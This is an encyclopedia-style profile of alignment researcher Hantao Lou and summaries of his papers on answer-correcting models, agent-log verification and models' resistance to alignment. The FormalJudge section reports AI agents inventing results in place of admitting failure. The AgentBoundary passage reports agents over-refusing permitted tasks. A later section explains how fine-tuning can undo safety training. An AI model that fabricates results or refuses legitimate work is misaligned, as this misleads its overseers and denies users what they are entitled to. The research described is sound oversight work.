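# Hantao Lou: Education, Research and Publications in AI Alignment

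## Education, research group and publications

Hantao Lou is a researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. He entered Peking University in 2022 to study artificial intelligence, in the class of 2026, and did most of his research there in the group of Yaodong Yang, an assistant professor who works on reinforcement learning and alignment. Between 2023 and early 2026, Lou co-authored at least seven papers as an undergraduate. He was the lead author of one and a joint lead author of three more. His other papers include a broad survey of the field and a study that won a Best Paper award at a major language-technology conference in 2025.

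### Education and path into research

Lou's degree programme was the Tong Class, a pilot class in artificial intelligence at Yuanpei College, one of Peking University's undergraduate colleges. *Tong* (通) is the first character of the Chinese word for "general-purpose", and the class's full name refers to artificial general intelligence. The university's Institute for Artificial Intelligence, founded in April 2019, set up the class through Yuanpei to train people with both a broad education and a command of AI, according to Peking University's 2023 prospectus for the class, *北京大学通用人工智能实验班（北大“通班”）2023年招生简章*. Teaching began in spring 2021. Song-Chun Zhu, a computer-vision researcher who heads the institute, leads both the class and its counterpart at Tsinghua University, as Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！* reported at the launch. Lou served as class monitor, a student representative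 role.

Lou joined Yang's laboratory in 2023, during his first two years of study. In a May 2024 CV, he described his work there as alignment, "Especially Value Alignment & Safety Alignment", and interpretability, which means trying to understand what goes on inside language models.

In summer 2024 Lou took part in MATS (ML Alignment and Theory Scholars), a programme that pairs new researchers with experienced alignment mentors. The cohort had about 90 scholars and 40 mentors. Its ten-week research phase took place in Berkeley, California, but Lou worked remotely. His mentor was Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at the AI company Anthropic. The MATS profile *Hantao Lou* gives his subject as model auditing, which he approached by comparing a model's internal features before and after further training. He then stayed on for the MATS extension, which offered further research time to scholars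 from the cohort.

On his homepage, Lou lists three main interests: the alignment of AI systems with human values and intentions, "scalable alignment methods", and responsible AI, in which he includes interpretability and evaluating language models' characteristics. He lists much the same subjects in his short GitHub biography. His homepage still described him as an undergraduate in June 2026, and his public profiles list no position after graduation.

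### The group around Yaodong Yang

Most of the institutions and groups that recur alongside Lou's name are connected to Lou's supervisor, Yang. He works at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the body behind the Tong Class, and leads its PKU Alignment and Interaction Research Lab (PAIR Lab). According to Singapore Conference on AI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), the lab works on decision making, strategic interaction and value alignment. PKU-Alignment, a team within the lab, describes itself on GitHub as a Peking University research team that works on alignment techniques for language models. It publishes its software openly, including tools for reinforcement learning under safety constraints.

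The Center for AI Safety and Governance also belongs to the institute, and Peking University names Yang as its executive director. Lou's CV lists him in PAIR Lab and his homepage lists him at the center, but Yang advised him in both, and the difference does not reflect a change of job. Yang is also chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, according to Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*.

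Lou often publishes with the same few colleagues. Jiaming Ji, a doctoral student under Yang, is an author of all six of Lou's papers from before 2026 and is listed first on four. Boyuan Chen followed almost the same path as Lou, entering Yuanpei College in September 2022 to study AI and becoming a research intern at PAIR Lab in May 2023. Chen was a joint first author of four of the papers, and Peking University chose him as one of its students of the year for 2025, as it reported in *Improving Lives with AI, One Question at a Time* (2026).

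Juntao Dai, another regular co-author, was a researcher at the Beijing Academy's LLM Safety Center in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Juntao DAI* (2025). Some of the papers use the name Josef Dai instead. The ACL Anthology, the standard archive of computational linguistics research, lists "Josef Dai" as an alternative name on its author page *Juntao Dai*.

Tianyi Qiu, who also publishes as Tianyi Alex Qiu, was a joint first author of the survey and of the Best Paper study, and has led separate theoretical work on how models learn from human preferences. Kaile Wang was another joint first author of the Best Paper study and worked with Lou on three other papers. Changye Li and Lou co-led a 2025 paper on the internals of multimodal models, which handle images or other media as well as text. Jiayi Zhou shared first authorship with Lou in 2024 and 2026.

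### How developers train a language model to behave

The group mostly studies how to change the behaviour of existing models, or how well those changes last.

The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text by training on an enormous amount of it. Suppose someone types, "I spilled red wine on the carpet. What do I do?" A model fresh from pre-training can draw on thousands of pages about stains, but it hasn't been taught that the person wants help. It may write sound advice, a joke, or the next paragraph of a short story.

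Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers commonly begin with questions paired with good answers, so the model learns to respond to the wine question with cleaning instructions. These pairs show the model what to imitate but not what to avoid.

A preference dataset fills that gap with entries that each contain a question and two answers, one marked as better. For the carpet, one answer might recommend blotting with a cloth and cold water, and the other scrubbing with bleach. A human annotator, or sometimes another AI model, marks the first as better. Much of the method's appeal is that comparing two answers usually takes less effort than writing a perfect one.

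Developers can use such pairs in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a separate reward model, which gives every answer a numerical score. A common rule turns the scores into a predicted preference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If the blotting answer scores 2 and the bleach answer 0, the rule predicts that people will prefer blotting about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until its predictions fit the annotators' choices. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers normally add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because otherwise the model may learn to give odd answers that score well but aren't good.

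Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely the model being trained is to produce it than a frozen copy of the starting model. Training on the pairs directly raises the blotting answer's score relative to the bleach answer's. DPO is simpler to run because it trains only one model and does not generate new answers during training, but it learns only from the pairs in the dataset.

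### Publications

In machine learning papers, the first author usually did the largest share of the work, and the last is often the supervisor. An asterisk marks authors who contributed equally. The author order and asterisks for five of the seven papers in the table come from Lou's own list, *Selected Publications*. The order for *Language Models Resist Alignment* comes from the conference proceedings, and the order for *FormalJudge* comes from the paper itself.

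| Year | Paper | Venue | Lou's place among the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | *AI Alignment: A Comprehensive Survey* | Preprint, later in ACM Computing Surveys | Fifth of 25 |
| 2024 | *Aligner* | NeurIPS 2024, oral presentation | Third of nine |
| 2024 | *Align Anything* | Preprint | Third of 19, one of five equal first authors |
| 2025 | *Stream Aligner* | AAAI 2025, poster in the AI alignment track | First of four |
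| 2025 | *Language Models Resist Alignment* | ACL 2025, Best Paper award | Seventh of ten |
| 2025 | *SAE-V* | ICML 2025, by Ji's account | First of four, equal with Changye Li |
| 2026 | *FormalJudge* | Preprint | Third of five, one of three equal first authors |

NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI are general conferences on machine learning and AI, and ACL is the main conference on computational linguistics. The ACL entry is the best documented, because the conference proceedings record the author order and the award for *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Lou and Chen each list an oral presentation for *Aligner*, a format that NeurIPS reserves for a small fraction of accepted papers. Chen's *Undergraduate Research Overview* lists eight authors for the paper, while Lou's list has nine. Lou's 2024 CV gave the same eight under an earlier title, so the ninth, Tianyi Qiu,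 probably joined for a later version. The publication status of *SAE-V* is less certain, because Lou still lists it as a preprint while Ji includes it among the papers that ICML accepted in 2025.

*Aligner* and *Stream Aligner* are about using a small second model to correct a larger model's answers. *Language Models Resist Alignment* is about how fine-tuned models tend to revert towards their pre-training behaviour. *Align Anything* provides data and software for aligning multimodal models, and *SAE-V* presents a method for studying their internal workings.

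The survey came first. Ji, Qiu, Chen and Borong Zhang are its joint first authors, and Lou is listed next. The 25 authors also include Zhu, the head of the Tong Class. The survey organises the field around four principles, abbreviated as RICE. Robustness means that a system keeps behaving as intended in unfamiliar or hostile conditions. Interpretability means that people can understand how it reaches its decisions. Controllability means that people can direct and correct it, and ethicality means that it respects human moral norms. The survey also divides research into "forward alignment", which covers ways of training a system to be aligned, such as RLHF, and "backward alignment", which covers ways of checking the result and governing its use. Lou's later papers are mostly on forward alignment, though his interest in interpretability and auditing belongs to backward alignment.

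### FormalJudge

Lou's most recent paper, *FormalJudge* (Zhou, Sheng et al., 2026), is about supervising AI agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, for example by booking travel or editing files. He shared first authorship with Jiayi Zhou and Yang Sheng. The project's code is in Lou's personal GitHub account, which suggests that he helped build it directly.

The usual way to supervise agents at scale is to have a second language model read the log of what an agent did and judge it. Zhou and colleagues object that this judge has the same weaknesses as the agent. It can overlook one constraint among many, make arithmetic errors, or accept a persuasive account from an agent that failed. In their alternative, the language model answers only small factual questions, and proof-checking software does the reasoning.

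The method first uses a language model to break the user's instruction into small facts that can be read from the log. Ordinary code then fills in what it can, such as prices and dates, and the language model answers only the questions that require reading, using only the relevant part of the log. Next, the system writes the rules that connect these facts in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proofs. Finally, Z3, a program that checks whether logical formulas hold, tests all the rules together. If any rule fails, the verdict is "unsafe".

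The paper illustrates this with a trip to Paris. The user sets a budget of $800 and adds that, if the agent books a flight, the hotel stay must start on the day of arrival. The agent finds a flight for $450 that lands on 16 March and a hotel for $300 from 15 March. The total of $750 is within budget, but the plan breaks the date rule because the hotel stay begins a day before the traveller arrives.

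In the same example, the paper's formula requires only that check-in fall on or after the arrival date, whereas the user asked for the same day. A hotel booked from 17 March would therefore satisfy the formula but break the instruction. Z3 can prove that the facts obey the rules, but it cannot check whether the facts are correct or whether the rules capture what the user meant. The language model can still make mistakes in both. The design makes these mistakes easier to find because each fact and each rule is written out separately.

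Zhou and colleagues tested the method on logs from seven agent models and three benchmarks, which cover unsafe actions, broken user constraints, and agents that invent results instead of admitting failure. They report an average improvement of 16.6% over language-model judges. A judge with 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size) detected deception by agents with 72 billion parameters with over 90% accuracy. This result is relevant to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. When the agents received the failed rules as feedback and tried again, their accuracy rose from 70.7% to 99.8% over three rounds, while feedback from language-model judges brought no improvement.

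The team had three leading models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, assess every log three times, and took the majority vote as the correct verdict. "Accuracy" in these figures therefore means agreement with a panel of language-model judges, the kind of judge the method is meant to replace. The panel is stronger and more expensive than any single judge, and voting should remove some random mistakes. But it would not remove mistakes that all three models share, and in those cases a correct proof would count as an error. The comparison is good evidence that the method agrees with the panel more often than a single model does, but weaker evidence about how often the panel is right.

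## Aligner and Stream Aligner: correcting a model's answers with a second model

RLHF and DPO change the parameters of the model that answers the user. Outsiders can't do this to a closed model such as GPT-4, and developers have to repeat the training for each new model. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed leaving the answering model, which they call the upstream model, unchanged. A small second model takes the user's question and the upstream model's answer, and writes an improved answer. They assumed that improving an answer is easier than writing a good one from scratch, so the second model can be much smaller than the upstream model.

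The later *Stream Aligner*, which Lou led, makes the corrections one sentence at a time while the upstream model is still writing.

### How Aligner works

The team started with 27,000 questions from public datasets and had several open models answer them, which produced about 57,000 question-answer pairs. GPT-4 then corrected about 43% of the pairs, human annotators 27%, and Llama2-70B-chat, an open model from Meta, about 7%. The team told GPT-4 to make as few changes as possible, and none if an answer was already harmless. The final training set had 50,000 entries, each with a question, an original answer and a corrected answer.

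Training can begin with a warm-up on examples whose "correction" is just the original answer, which teaches the small model to copy by default. The model then trains on real corrections. In an early version of the paper, Ji and colleagues wrote that they usually skipped the warm-up because it was hard to tell how many copying examples to use.

The training objective is to minimise this loss:

Loss = −average of log μ(correction | original answer, question)

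Here μ is the probability the corrector assigns to the reference correction, given the question and the original answer. The loss falls as that probability rises, so training rewards the corrector for reproducing what the editors wrote. This is ordinary fine-tuning with the original answer added to the input, and the team needed to change only one line of standard training code. The loss doesn't measure helpfulness or harm directly, so the corrector learns about both from the editors' corrections, including their mistakes.

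Ji and colleagues derive the loss by treating the two models as one system. They take the probability of a corrected answer to be the probability that the upstream model writes the original, multiplied by the probability that the corrector turns it into the correction, though strictly this product should be summed over every original answer that could lead to the same correction. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and the upstream model's term drops out because training the corrector can't change it. As a result, the method needs only the upstream model's text, and one trained corrector can work with any number of models, including closed ones.

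In one of the paper's examples, a parent had caught their daughter watching YouTube against the rules. Alpaca-7B, a small open model, advised taking away her tablet privileges. The 7-billion-parameter (7B) corrector acknowledged the parent's anger and suggested talking to her and letting her earn the privileges back. Other corrections were less useful. When a user was proud of building a shelf from odd parts, the 13B corrector copied the first few sentences of Llama2-70B-chat's reply, then added a long, rambling offer of encouragement.

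The team also found a direction in a corrector's internal activity that controls how much it rewrites. Adding this direction produced heavier edits, and subtracting it produced near-copies of the original. The difference between copying and correcting showed up mainly in the early layers, which suggests that the model determines how much to change before it computes the new wording.

### How well Aligner worked

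Ji and colleagues trained correctors with 2B, 7B and 13B parameters and attached them to 11 upstream models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and several open models. They used five datasets: emotional conversations requiring empathy; dialogues to summarise, which they label "reasoning"; BeaverTails and HarmfulQA, two sets of questions about harmful topics; and TruthfulQA, which tests honesty. They scored answers to the harmful-topic questions separately for helpfulness and harmlessness.

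For most of these scores, GPT-4 compared the original and corrected answers, and the team calculated a net win rate:

Net win rate = (wins − losses) / (wins + losses + draws) × 100%

If the corrected answer wins 50 comparisons out of 100, loses 28 and draws 22, the score is 22% (50% minus 28%). The "improvements" in helpfulness that the paper reports are scores of this kind. A score of 22% doesn't mean that the answers became 22% more helpful, because the score doesn't measure how large each improvement was.

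The main result in the abstract is that the 7B corrector improved helpfulness by 68.9% on average, which matches the mean of the empathy and summarisation scores (82.5% and 55.2%). The two scores that the paper labels "helpfulness" averaged 27.6% and 16.1%. Their mean, 21.9%, also appears in the body of the paper, and an early version of the abstract gave 18%. The lower figures better indicate how much the corrector helps with questions about harmful topics, while 68.9% mostly reflects warmer replies and better summaries. For harmlessness, the average was 23.8% in the preprint and 22.8% in Ji and colleagues' published abstract.

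With the corrector, some upstream models became less helpful on HarmfulQA. The team also compared the corrector with self-critique, in which the upstream model criticises and revises its own answer, and with asking the model to revise its answer according to written principles.

| Upstream model | Measure | Revision by principles | Self-critique | 7B Aligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 26.6% | 17.5% |
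| GPT-4 | Harmlessness | 9.7% | 15.3% | 26.9% |
| Llama2-13B-chat | Helpfulness | −0.5% | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| Llama2-13B-chat | Harmlessness | 27.4% | 11.1% | 19.5% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Helpfulness | 20.0% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Alpaca2-7B | Harmlessness | 24.1% | 14.4% | 58.9% |

Aligner was far ahead on Alpaca2-7B, the weakest of these models, but GPT-4's own revisions improved its helpfulness more than Aligner's did. This makes sense because GPT-4 has much more knowledge to draw on when revising than a 7B model. The early version of the paper swapped GPT-4's two Aligner scores, so some descriptions of the work credit Aligner with a 26.9% gain in helpfulness.

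Alpaca-7B with Aligner beat a version retrained with DPO by 49.1% on helpfulness and tied with it on harmlessness. It beat a version retrained with RLHF by 24.4% on helpfulness and 21.9% on harmlessness. Ji and colleagues estimate that for a 70B upstream model, DPO takes about 11 times the training resources of an Aligner, and RLHF more than 22 times.

The corrections can also serve as training data for the upstream model, which removes the need to run a corrector afterwards. Fine-tuning a 70B model on corrections from the 13B Aligner improved its helpfulness by 8.2% and its harmlessness by 61.6%. This is weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model helps train a stronger one. But when the team used corrections as preference pairs for Alpaca-7B, helpfulness fell by 38.9% with RLHF and 51.3% with DPO, because the models became overcautious. Any fine-tuned model can also lose its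 new behaviour in later training.

All these win rates call for caution because GPT-4 wrote the largest share of the corrections and also judged the results. A corrector could therefore score well by imitating GPT-4's style. Language-model judges also tend to favour longer answers. The corrections made GPT-4's answers about 60% longer and more than tripled the length of Claude 2's, but they shortened Llama2-70B-chat's by about a quarter.

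Ji and colleagues checked for this with a blind comparison by human raters. With the 2B corrector on GPT-4, the net win rate for helpfulness was 14.0% in the human ratings and 12.5% in the GPT-4 judge's ratings. For harmlessness, the rates were 25.4% and 29.2%. The 2B corrector also raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 55.0% to 58.3% on AlpacaEval, a public leaderboard that adjusts for answer length. The gains therefore probably don't come only from the GPT-4 judge's biases, though the human check covered just four of the 11 upstream models.

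### Stream Aligner

Aligner added little on tasks that depend on knowledge or reasoning. The 7B version raised GPT-4's score on a mathematics benchmark by 0.1%. A corrector given a complete but wrong solution has to find the mistake and redo everything that follows from it, which takes about as much skill as solving the problem.

In *Stream Aligner*, Lou, Ji and colleagues (2025) tried to leave more of that work to the upstream model. The upstream model writes one sentence, and the corrector either copies or rewrites it. The result goes back to the upstream model as the beginning of its answer, and that model writes the next sentence. This repeats until the answer is complete or reaches a maximum length.

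Suppose a shop sells pens at three for £2, and a customer with a 10% discount wants twelve. The upstream model writes, "Twelve pens make four groups of three." The corrector copies this sentence. The upstream model continues, "At £2 a group, that comes to £6," and the corrector changes £6 to £8. The upstream model continues from the corrected line and works out that the discount is 80p and the price £7.20. The corrector had to fix only one multiplication. Under the original method, it would have received a finished answer of £5.40 and had to redo the discount as well.

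Stream Aligner has the same training objective as Aligner, except that the corrector learns to rewrite only the latest sentence, given the question and the answer so far. Lou and colleagues built two training datasets, one from about 22,500 conversation prompts and one from 3,504 mathematics problems. GPT-4 and two large open models wrote the corrections, following the instruction to "rewrite the bad, improve the neutral, and keep the good."

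#### Results on helpfulness and harmlessness

The abstract reports that a 2B corrector improved Llama2-70B-chat by up to 41.2% in helpfulness and 36.0% in harmlessness. These are again net win rates with GPT-4 as the judge. The text also gives a maximum of 76.1% for helpfulness, because the result depends heavily on how many rounds of correction the answer goes through:

| Rounds of correction | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
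|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.2% | −29.2% |
| 3 | 76.1% | 9.7% |
| 4 | 73.4% | −23.1% |
| 5 | 62.7% | −13.0% |
| 7 | 41.2% | 36.0% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 22.2% |

Helpfulness peaked after three rounds and then fell, which Lou and colleagues attribute to the answers becoming too wordy. Harmlessness peaked in round seven, and the abstract's two figures come from that round. For most of the first six rounds, GPT-4 judged the corrected answers more harmful than the originals.

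The harmlessness scores are also noisy. With one more corrected sentence, a 9.7% gain became a 23.1% loss. The extra correction probably didn't cause that swing, and the team blames unstable evaluation. Every harmlessness score from round seven onwards was between 20% and 36%, so the gain in longer answers is probably real, but 36.0% is the best of several noisy results. Someone using the method would have to choose the number of rounds in advance.

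For comparison, the paper lists the original Aligner at 21.3% for helpfulness and 7.2% for harmlessness on the same upstream model. Lou and colleagues describe their result as better than the 7B Aligner's. However, *Aligner* gives the same 21.3% and 7.2% figures for its 2B version, so the comparison may be between two correctors of the same size.

#### Results in mathematics

An 8B corrector raised Llama3-70B-Instruct's accuracy on math problems by 3.5 percentage points, or about 25 problems in a test of 700. The weaker Llama3-8B-Instruct gained 11.3 points with the 8B corrector and 6.1 points with a 2B corrector, which took about half as long to run. In a separate comparison on Llama3-8B-Instruct, Stream Aligner raised accuracy by 5.8 points and DPO raised it by 0.3, while ordinary fine-tuning lowered it by 0.5.

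Lou and colleagues also trained a 70B corrector for the 70B upstream model. After 15 rounds it had added about 3.6 points, almost the same as the 8B corrector, and five more rounds brought the gain to 4.1. They take this as evidence that the method draws mainly on what the upstream model already knows, since a much larger corrector would otherwise have helped much more. The result fits that explanation, but a strong model may also simply have had few mistakes left to fix, because the problems came from the three easiest of the benchmark's five levels.

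The comparison with the original Aligner is stronger evidence. On the same upstream model, a 2B Stream Aligner did about as well in mathematics as a 70B Aligner. It should have done far worse if it had been solving the problems itself.

#### Costs and limits

Both methods run a second model for every answer. Aligner also makes the user wait, because it can't start until the upstream model has finished. Lou and colleagues found that the delay before the first word was ten times as long with Aligner as with Stream Aligner, and that Stream Aligner took 20% less time per token (a word or piece of a word).

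The sentence-by-sentence loop requires the upstream model to continue an answer that another model has partly written. This is easy with open models, the only kind that Lou and colleagues tested, but not every commercial service allows it.

The team also acknowledges that the method depends on good correction data and that small correctors struggle with hard questions unlike those they were trained on. Sentence-level data is harder to obtain than ordinary preference data. Lou and colleagues found no suitable dataset for either task, so they made their own.

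### Later work on correction modules

The upstream models in both papers date from 2023 and 2024, and today's models make far fewer of the mistakes that these correctors were trained to fix. Researchers still use the idea, but they have changed either how the corrector runs or what it corrects.

Campbell, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMs*, object that a separate corrector requires the operator to host another model, which must process the whole conversation again before it can write anything. They instead use adapters, small sets of extra parameters that switch on inside the upstream model. One adapter classifies the harm in an answer, for example as violence or social bias, and another that specialises in that harm rewrites the answer. Because the adapters can reuse the model's earlier computation on the conversation,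 the delay stays constant as the conversation grows.

This design loses one of Aligner's main advantages, because adding adapters requires access to the model's parameters. Campbell and colleagues also report that the unmodified Granite models, simply prompted to correct the answer, did about as well as the trained adapters, which weakens the case for trained correctors. Together with GPT-4's self-critique result, this suggests that a capable model can often fix a harmful answer with only an instruction.

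Other researchers have applied the corrector to AI agents, where a mistake can lead to a harmful action before anyone reads an answer. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built Thought-Aligner, which rewrites an agent's written reasoning just before the agent acts on it. It is trained in Aligner's two stages, first on safe thoughts to copy and then on unsafe thoughts with corrections. In their presentation of the work, they report improvements of 23% in safety and 5% in helpfulness, with a delay of under a tenth of a second for the 1.5B version. *MirrorGuard* (2026) applies the same rule to agents that operate a computer. Its corrector must repeat a safe thought word for word, rewrite an unsafe one, and refuse if the user's instruction is unsafe.

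The most thorough test is *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026), which came from Yaodong Yang's group but did not involve Lou. It gave agents pairs of closely matched tasks, one that looked risky but was permitted and one that looked routine but involved a forbidden action. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of the forbidden actions but completed only 28.7% of the permitted tasks, so much of its safety came from refusing too often.

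Yang and colleagues then trained a 14B corrector to rewrite the agents' reasoning, including unnecessary refusals. Across ten combinations of models and agent software, it raised the share of permitted tasks completed by an average of 18.2 percentage points and the share of forbidden actions blocked by 5.4 points. With the corrector, GPT-5.5 completed 57.8% of the permitted tasks, and the completion rate of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, rose from 58.7% to 68.4%.

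The team also ran the same 14B model as a corrector without the special training, which separates the effect of training from the effect of having a second model rewrite the reasoning. The untrained corrector raised GPT-5.5's completion rate to 46.7%, well over half of the total gain, but blocking fell to 87.6%. Training added another 11 points of completion and brought blocking back to 99.5%, so it mattered most for telling permitted actions from forbidden ones. However, on the full set of tasks, which also included openly harmful requests and ordinary harmless ones, GPT-5.5's overall safety score fell from 99.4% to 95.5% with the trained corrector.

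## The study of why language models resist alignment

Unlike Aligner, most alignment methods change the model itself, and the change can be easy to undo. A developer can fine-tune a model on thousands of examples until it reliably refuses dangerous requests, but a much smaller round of later training can weaken those refusals. This can happen by accident, because even harmless training data sometimes weakens them.

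In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji and colleagues, including Lou as seventh of ten authors, argue that models resist alignment because of elasticity, the tendency of a fine-tuned model to return towards its pre-training behaviour when trained further. One part of elasticity is resistance, which means that moving a model away from its pre-training behaviour is harder than moving it back. The other is rebound, which means that the more successfully fine-tuning has changed a model, the faster training in the opposite direction undoes the change. Both are claims about how training changes probabilities and do not require the model to have goals.

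The team released a preprint in 2024 and published the paper, which won the Best Paper award, at ACL's July 2025 meeting in Vienna.

### The argument from compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it well. A compression program can give short codes to tokens to which the model assigns a high probability and long codes to the others. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a 1 in 2 chance takes one bit and a token with a 1 in 8 chance takes three. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to the training data, which shortens the code for that data.

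Ji and colleagues represent each dataset as a tree in which every branch is a possible next token. They cut the tree off at a fixed depth because a model with a limited number of parameters can't store every long sequence. They then consider a model trained on three datasets. A large one stands for pre-training, a small one for alignment, and an even smaller one for later fine-tuning. Their theorem describes how well the model still compresses the first two datasets as the third grows.

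The study finds that the change in code length per token is inversely proportional to the size of the dataset. If the pre-training dataset is 1,000 times as large as the alignment dataset, and later training shortens the code for pre-training text by 0.0001 bits per token, the code for alignment text becomes about 0.1 bits per token longer. The probability of an alignment token that started at 50% would fall to about 47%, while the probabilities of pre-training tokens would barely change.

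The ratio arises because the two changes in compressed length nearly cancel out. If the model already compresses the two datasets together as well as it can, a very small change to the model barely affects their total compressed length. There are 1,000 pre-training tokens for every alignment token, so saving 0.0001 bits on each pre-training token balances a loss of 0.1 bits on each alignment token.

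Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force acts on both, and the softer one stretches further. A spring's stiffness corresponds to the size of a dataset, and its stretch corresponds to the change in how far the model's outputs differ from that dataset. If the alignment dataset is 1,000 times smaller than the other, its spring stretches 1,000 times as far. Unlike a stretched spring, which contracts when released, a fine-tuned model stays as it is until someone trains it again.

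The theorem's signs are less reliable than its ratio. In an earlier version of the paper's proof, a higher "normalised compression rate" means better compression, and the rate rises for both datasets. Taken literally, later training therefore improves the fit to both. In a later version, a lower rate means better compression. The rate falls slightly for the pre-training data and rises by a much larger amount for the alignment data, which matches the team's description in words.

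Even the later proof doesn't establish that alignment is what gets worse. Its calculation of the change for the larger dataset omits a correction that is as large as the result. With the correction included, both signs reverse, and a little unrelated data slightly improves the fit to the small dataset. The 1,000-to-1 ratio still holds, but experiments have to establish the direction of the changes.

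The theorem also simplifies how developers train models by assuming that the model learns from all three datasets together. In practice, developers pre-train a model, then align it, and fine-tune it later. A model that has just finished fine-tuning may not have reached the best compromise between its old and new data, so the two changes may not cancel out. The theorem also assumes that the datasets are independent, although unsafe examples contradict safe ones. Finally, it assumes that all the datasets follow the same Pareto distribution, in which a few items account for a large share of the total. The team calls this last assumption the theory's main limitation.

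### Testing resistance

To test resistance, the team fine-tuned three base models, Llama2-7B, Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B, on data from Alpaca (general instructions), TruthfulQA or BeaverTails. They saved a copy of each model, called a checkpoint, at three points during training, and had the checkpoints answer new questions. They then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones, which they call forward alignment, and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones, which they call inverse alignment.

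The training loss was lower going back in all 27 comparisons. With Llama2-7B on Alpaca, for example, it was 0.1589 from the second checkpoint to the first and 0.2018 in the other direction. The largest gap was 0.2268 against 0.3229, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. The losses between the first and last checkpoints, with the backward direction first, were:

| Dataset | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
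|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 0.1666 / 0.2346 | 0.1835 / 0.2345 | 0.2341 / 0.2589 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.2011 / 0.2542 | 0.1825 / 0.2429 | 0.2393 / 0.2898 |
| BeaverTails | 0.2845 / 0.2883 | 0.2464 / 0.2606 | 0.2277 / 0.2709 |

The consistency of the gaps is more convincing than their size. On BeaverTails, the dataset most relevant to safety, five of the six gaps for the Llama2 models were below 0.01. The two training directions also use different target texts. If earlier checkpoints generate more predictable answers, training back toward them will give a lower loss even if the model is no easier to change in that direction.

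A further test on Llama2-7B partly addresses this objection. The team used KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare the retrained model's outputs with those of the checkpoint it was meant to match. Between the first two checkpoints, the divergence was 0.2796 going back and 0.4568 going forward.

### Testing rebound

The rebound experiment used Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. The team trained them on 1,000 to 10,000 "positive" examples, which were either favourable film reviews or safe answers to risky questions. They then trained each model on a smaller range of "negative" examples and used separate models to score its output for sentiment or safety.

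Models with more positive training started with better scores, but their scores fell faster during the negative training and ended up worse. The scores fell steeply at first and then levelled off. Ji and colleagues attribute the steep fall to rebound and the levelling off to resistance, since by then the model is already close to its pre-training behaviour.

They also measured how much negative data it took to return a model's outputs almost to those of the original model. Llama2-7B needed about 24% less after 10,000 safe examples than after 1,000, and Gemma-2B about 35% less. So the extra safety training made the models safer but did not make the improvement harder to undo.

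The pattern also appeared when the team used DPO or reinforcement learning for the second stage, and when they reversed the order and trained on negative examples first. The reversed test shows that elasticity isn't specific to harmful behaviour, since a model trained towards negative film reviews also returned quickly.

Rebound grew with model size in Qwen models of 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters. It also grew with pre-training data in TinyLlama, a small model whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training. The main comparison used checkpoints after 2.0, 2.5 and 3.0 trillion tokens. In additional tests on earlier checkpoints, the team found almost no resistance to negative training at 0.1 trillion tokens but clear resistance at 0.5 trillion.

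The comparison of checkpoints from one training run is the best support for the idea that pre-training data causes the resistance, though those checkpoints differ in more than the amount of text they have seen. The finding that more alignment data leads to a faster fall fits the theorem less well, since the theorem implies that ten times as much alignment data should make the imbalance ten times smaller. The spring comparison could explain the finding, because a spring stretched further exerts more force, but the theorem contains no such effect. The theorem also covers only later training that uses very little data compared with alignment, while some of the experiments used twice as many negative examples as positive ones.

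### A competing explanation

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Huang, Chen and Dong, 2026) reproduced the rapid return on newer models but gave a different explanation, which depends on the model's current answers and not on the size of the pre-training dataset.

Each step of ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the token in the training example and lowers the alternatives, with the most downward pressure on the tokens to which the model currently gives the highest probability. Suppose a model refuses 90% of dangerous requests. Nearly all of the pressure falls on a single word if every refusal begins with it, but the pressure is spread out if refusals begin in ten different ways.

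Huang and colleagues call this effect the rebound force. In its simplest form, it is:

Rebound force = −(chance of an aligned answer × narrowness of aligned answers) + (chance of a misaligned answer × narrowness of misaligned answers)

Narrowness is the sum of the squared probabilities of the possible next tokens. It is 1 if the model always chooses the same token and 0.1 if it chooses equally among ten. If the misaligned answers in the example also begin in ten ways, the force is −0.89 with a single refusal and −0.08 with ten. A negative force reduces alignment. The force tends to be positive for a model that is mostly misaligned, so the formula predicts that such a model will move back towards alignment.

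The team tested this on the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-8B, but left Qwen out of the safety tests because it had already received safety training. In one experiment they trained models to be safe and then unsafe. In another they first induced emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples produces bad behaviour in unrelated areas, and then trained the models on harmless answers. The safe and misaligned behaviours both disappeared quickly, however long the first stage had lasted. Ji and colleagues had found that behaviour faded faster after more training, so the new tests are better evidence that models revert than that the amount of earlier training affects how fast they do so.

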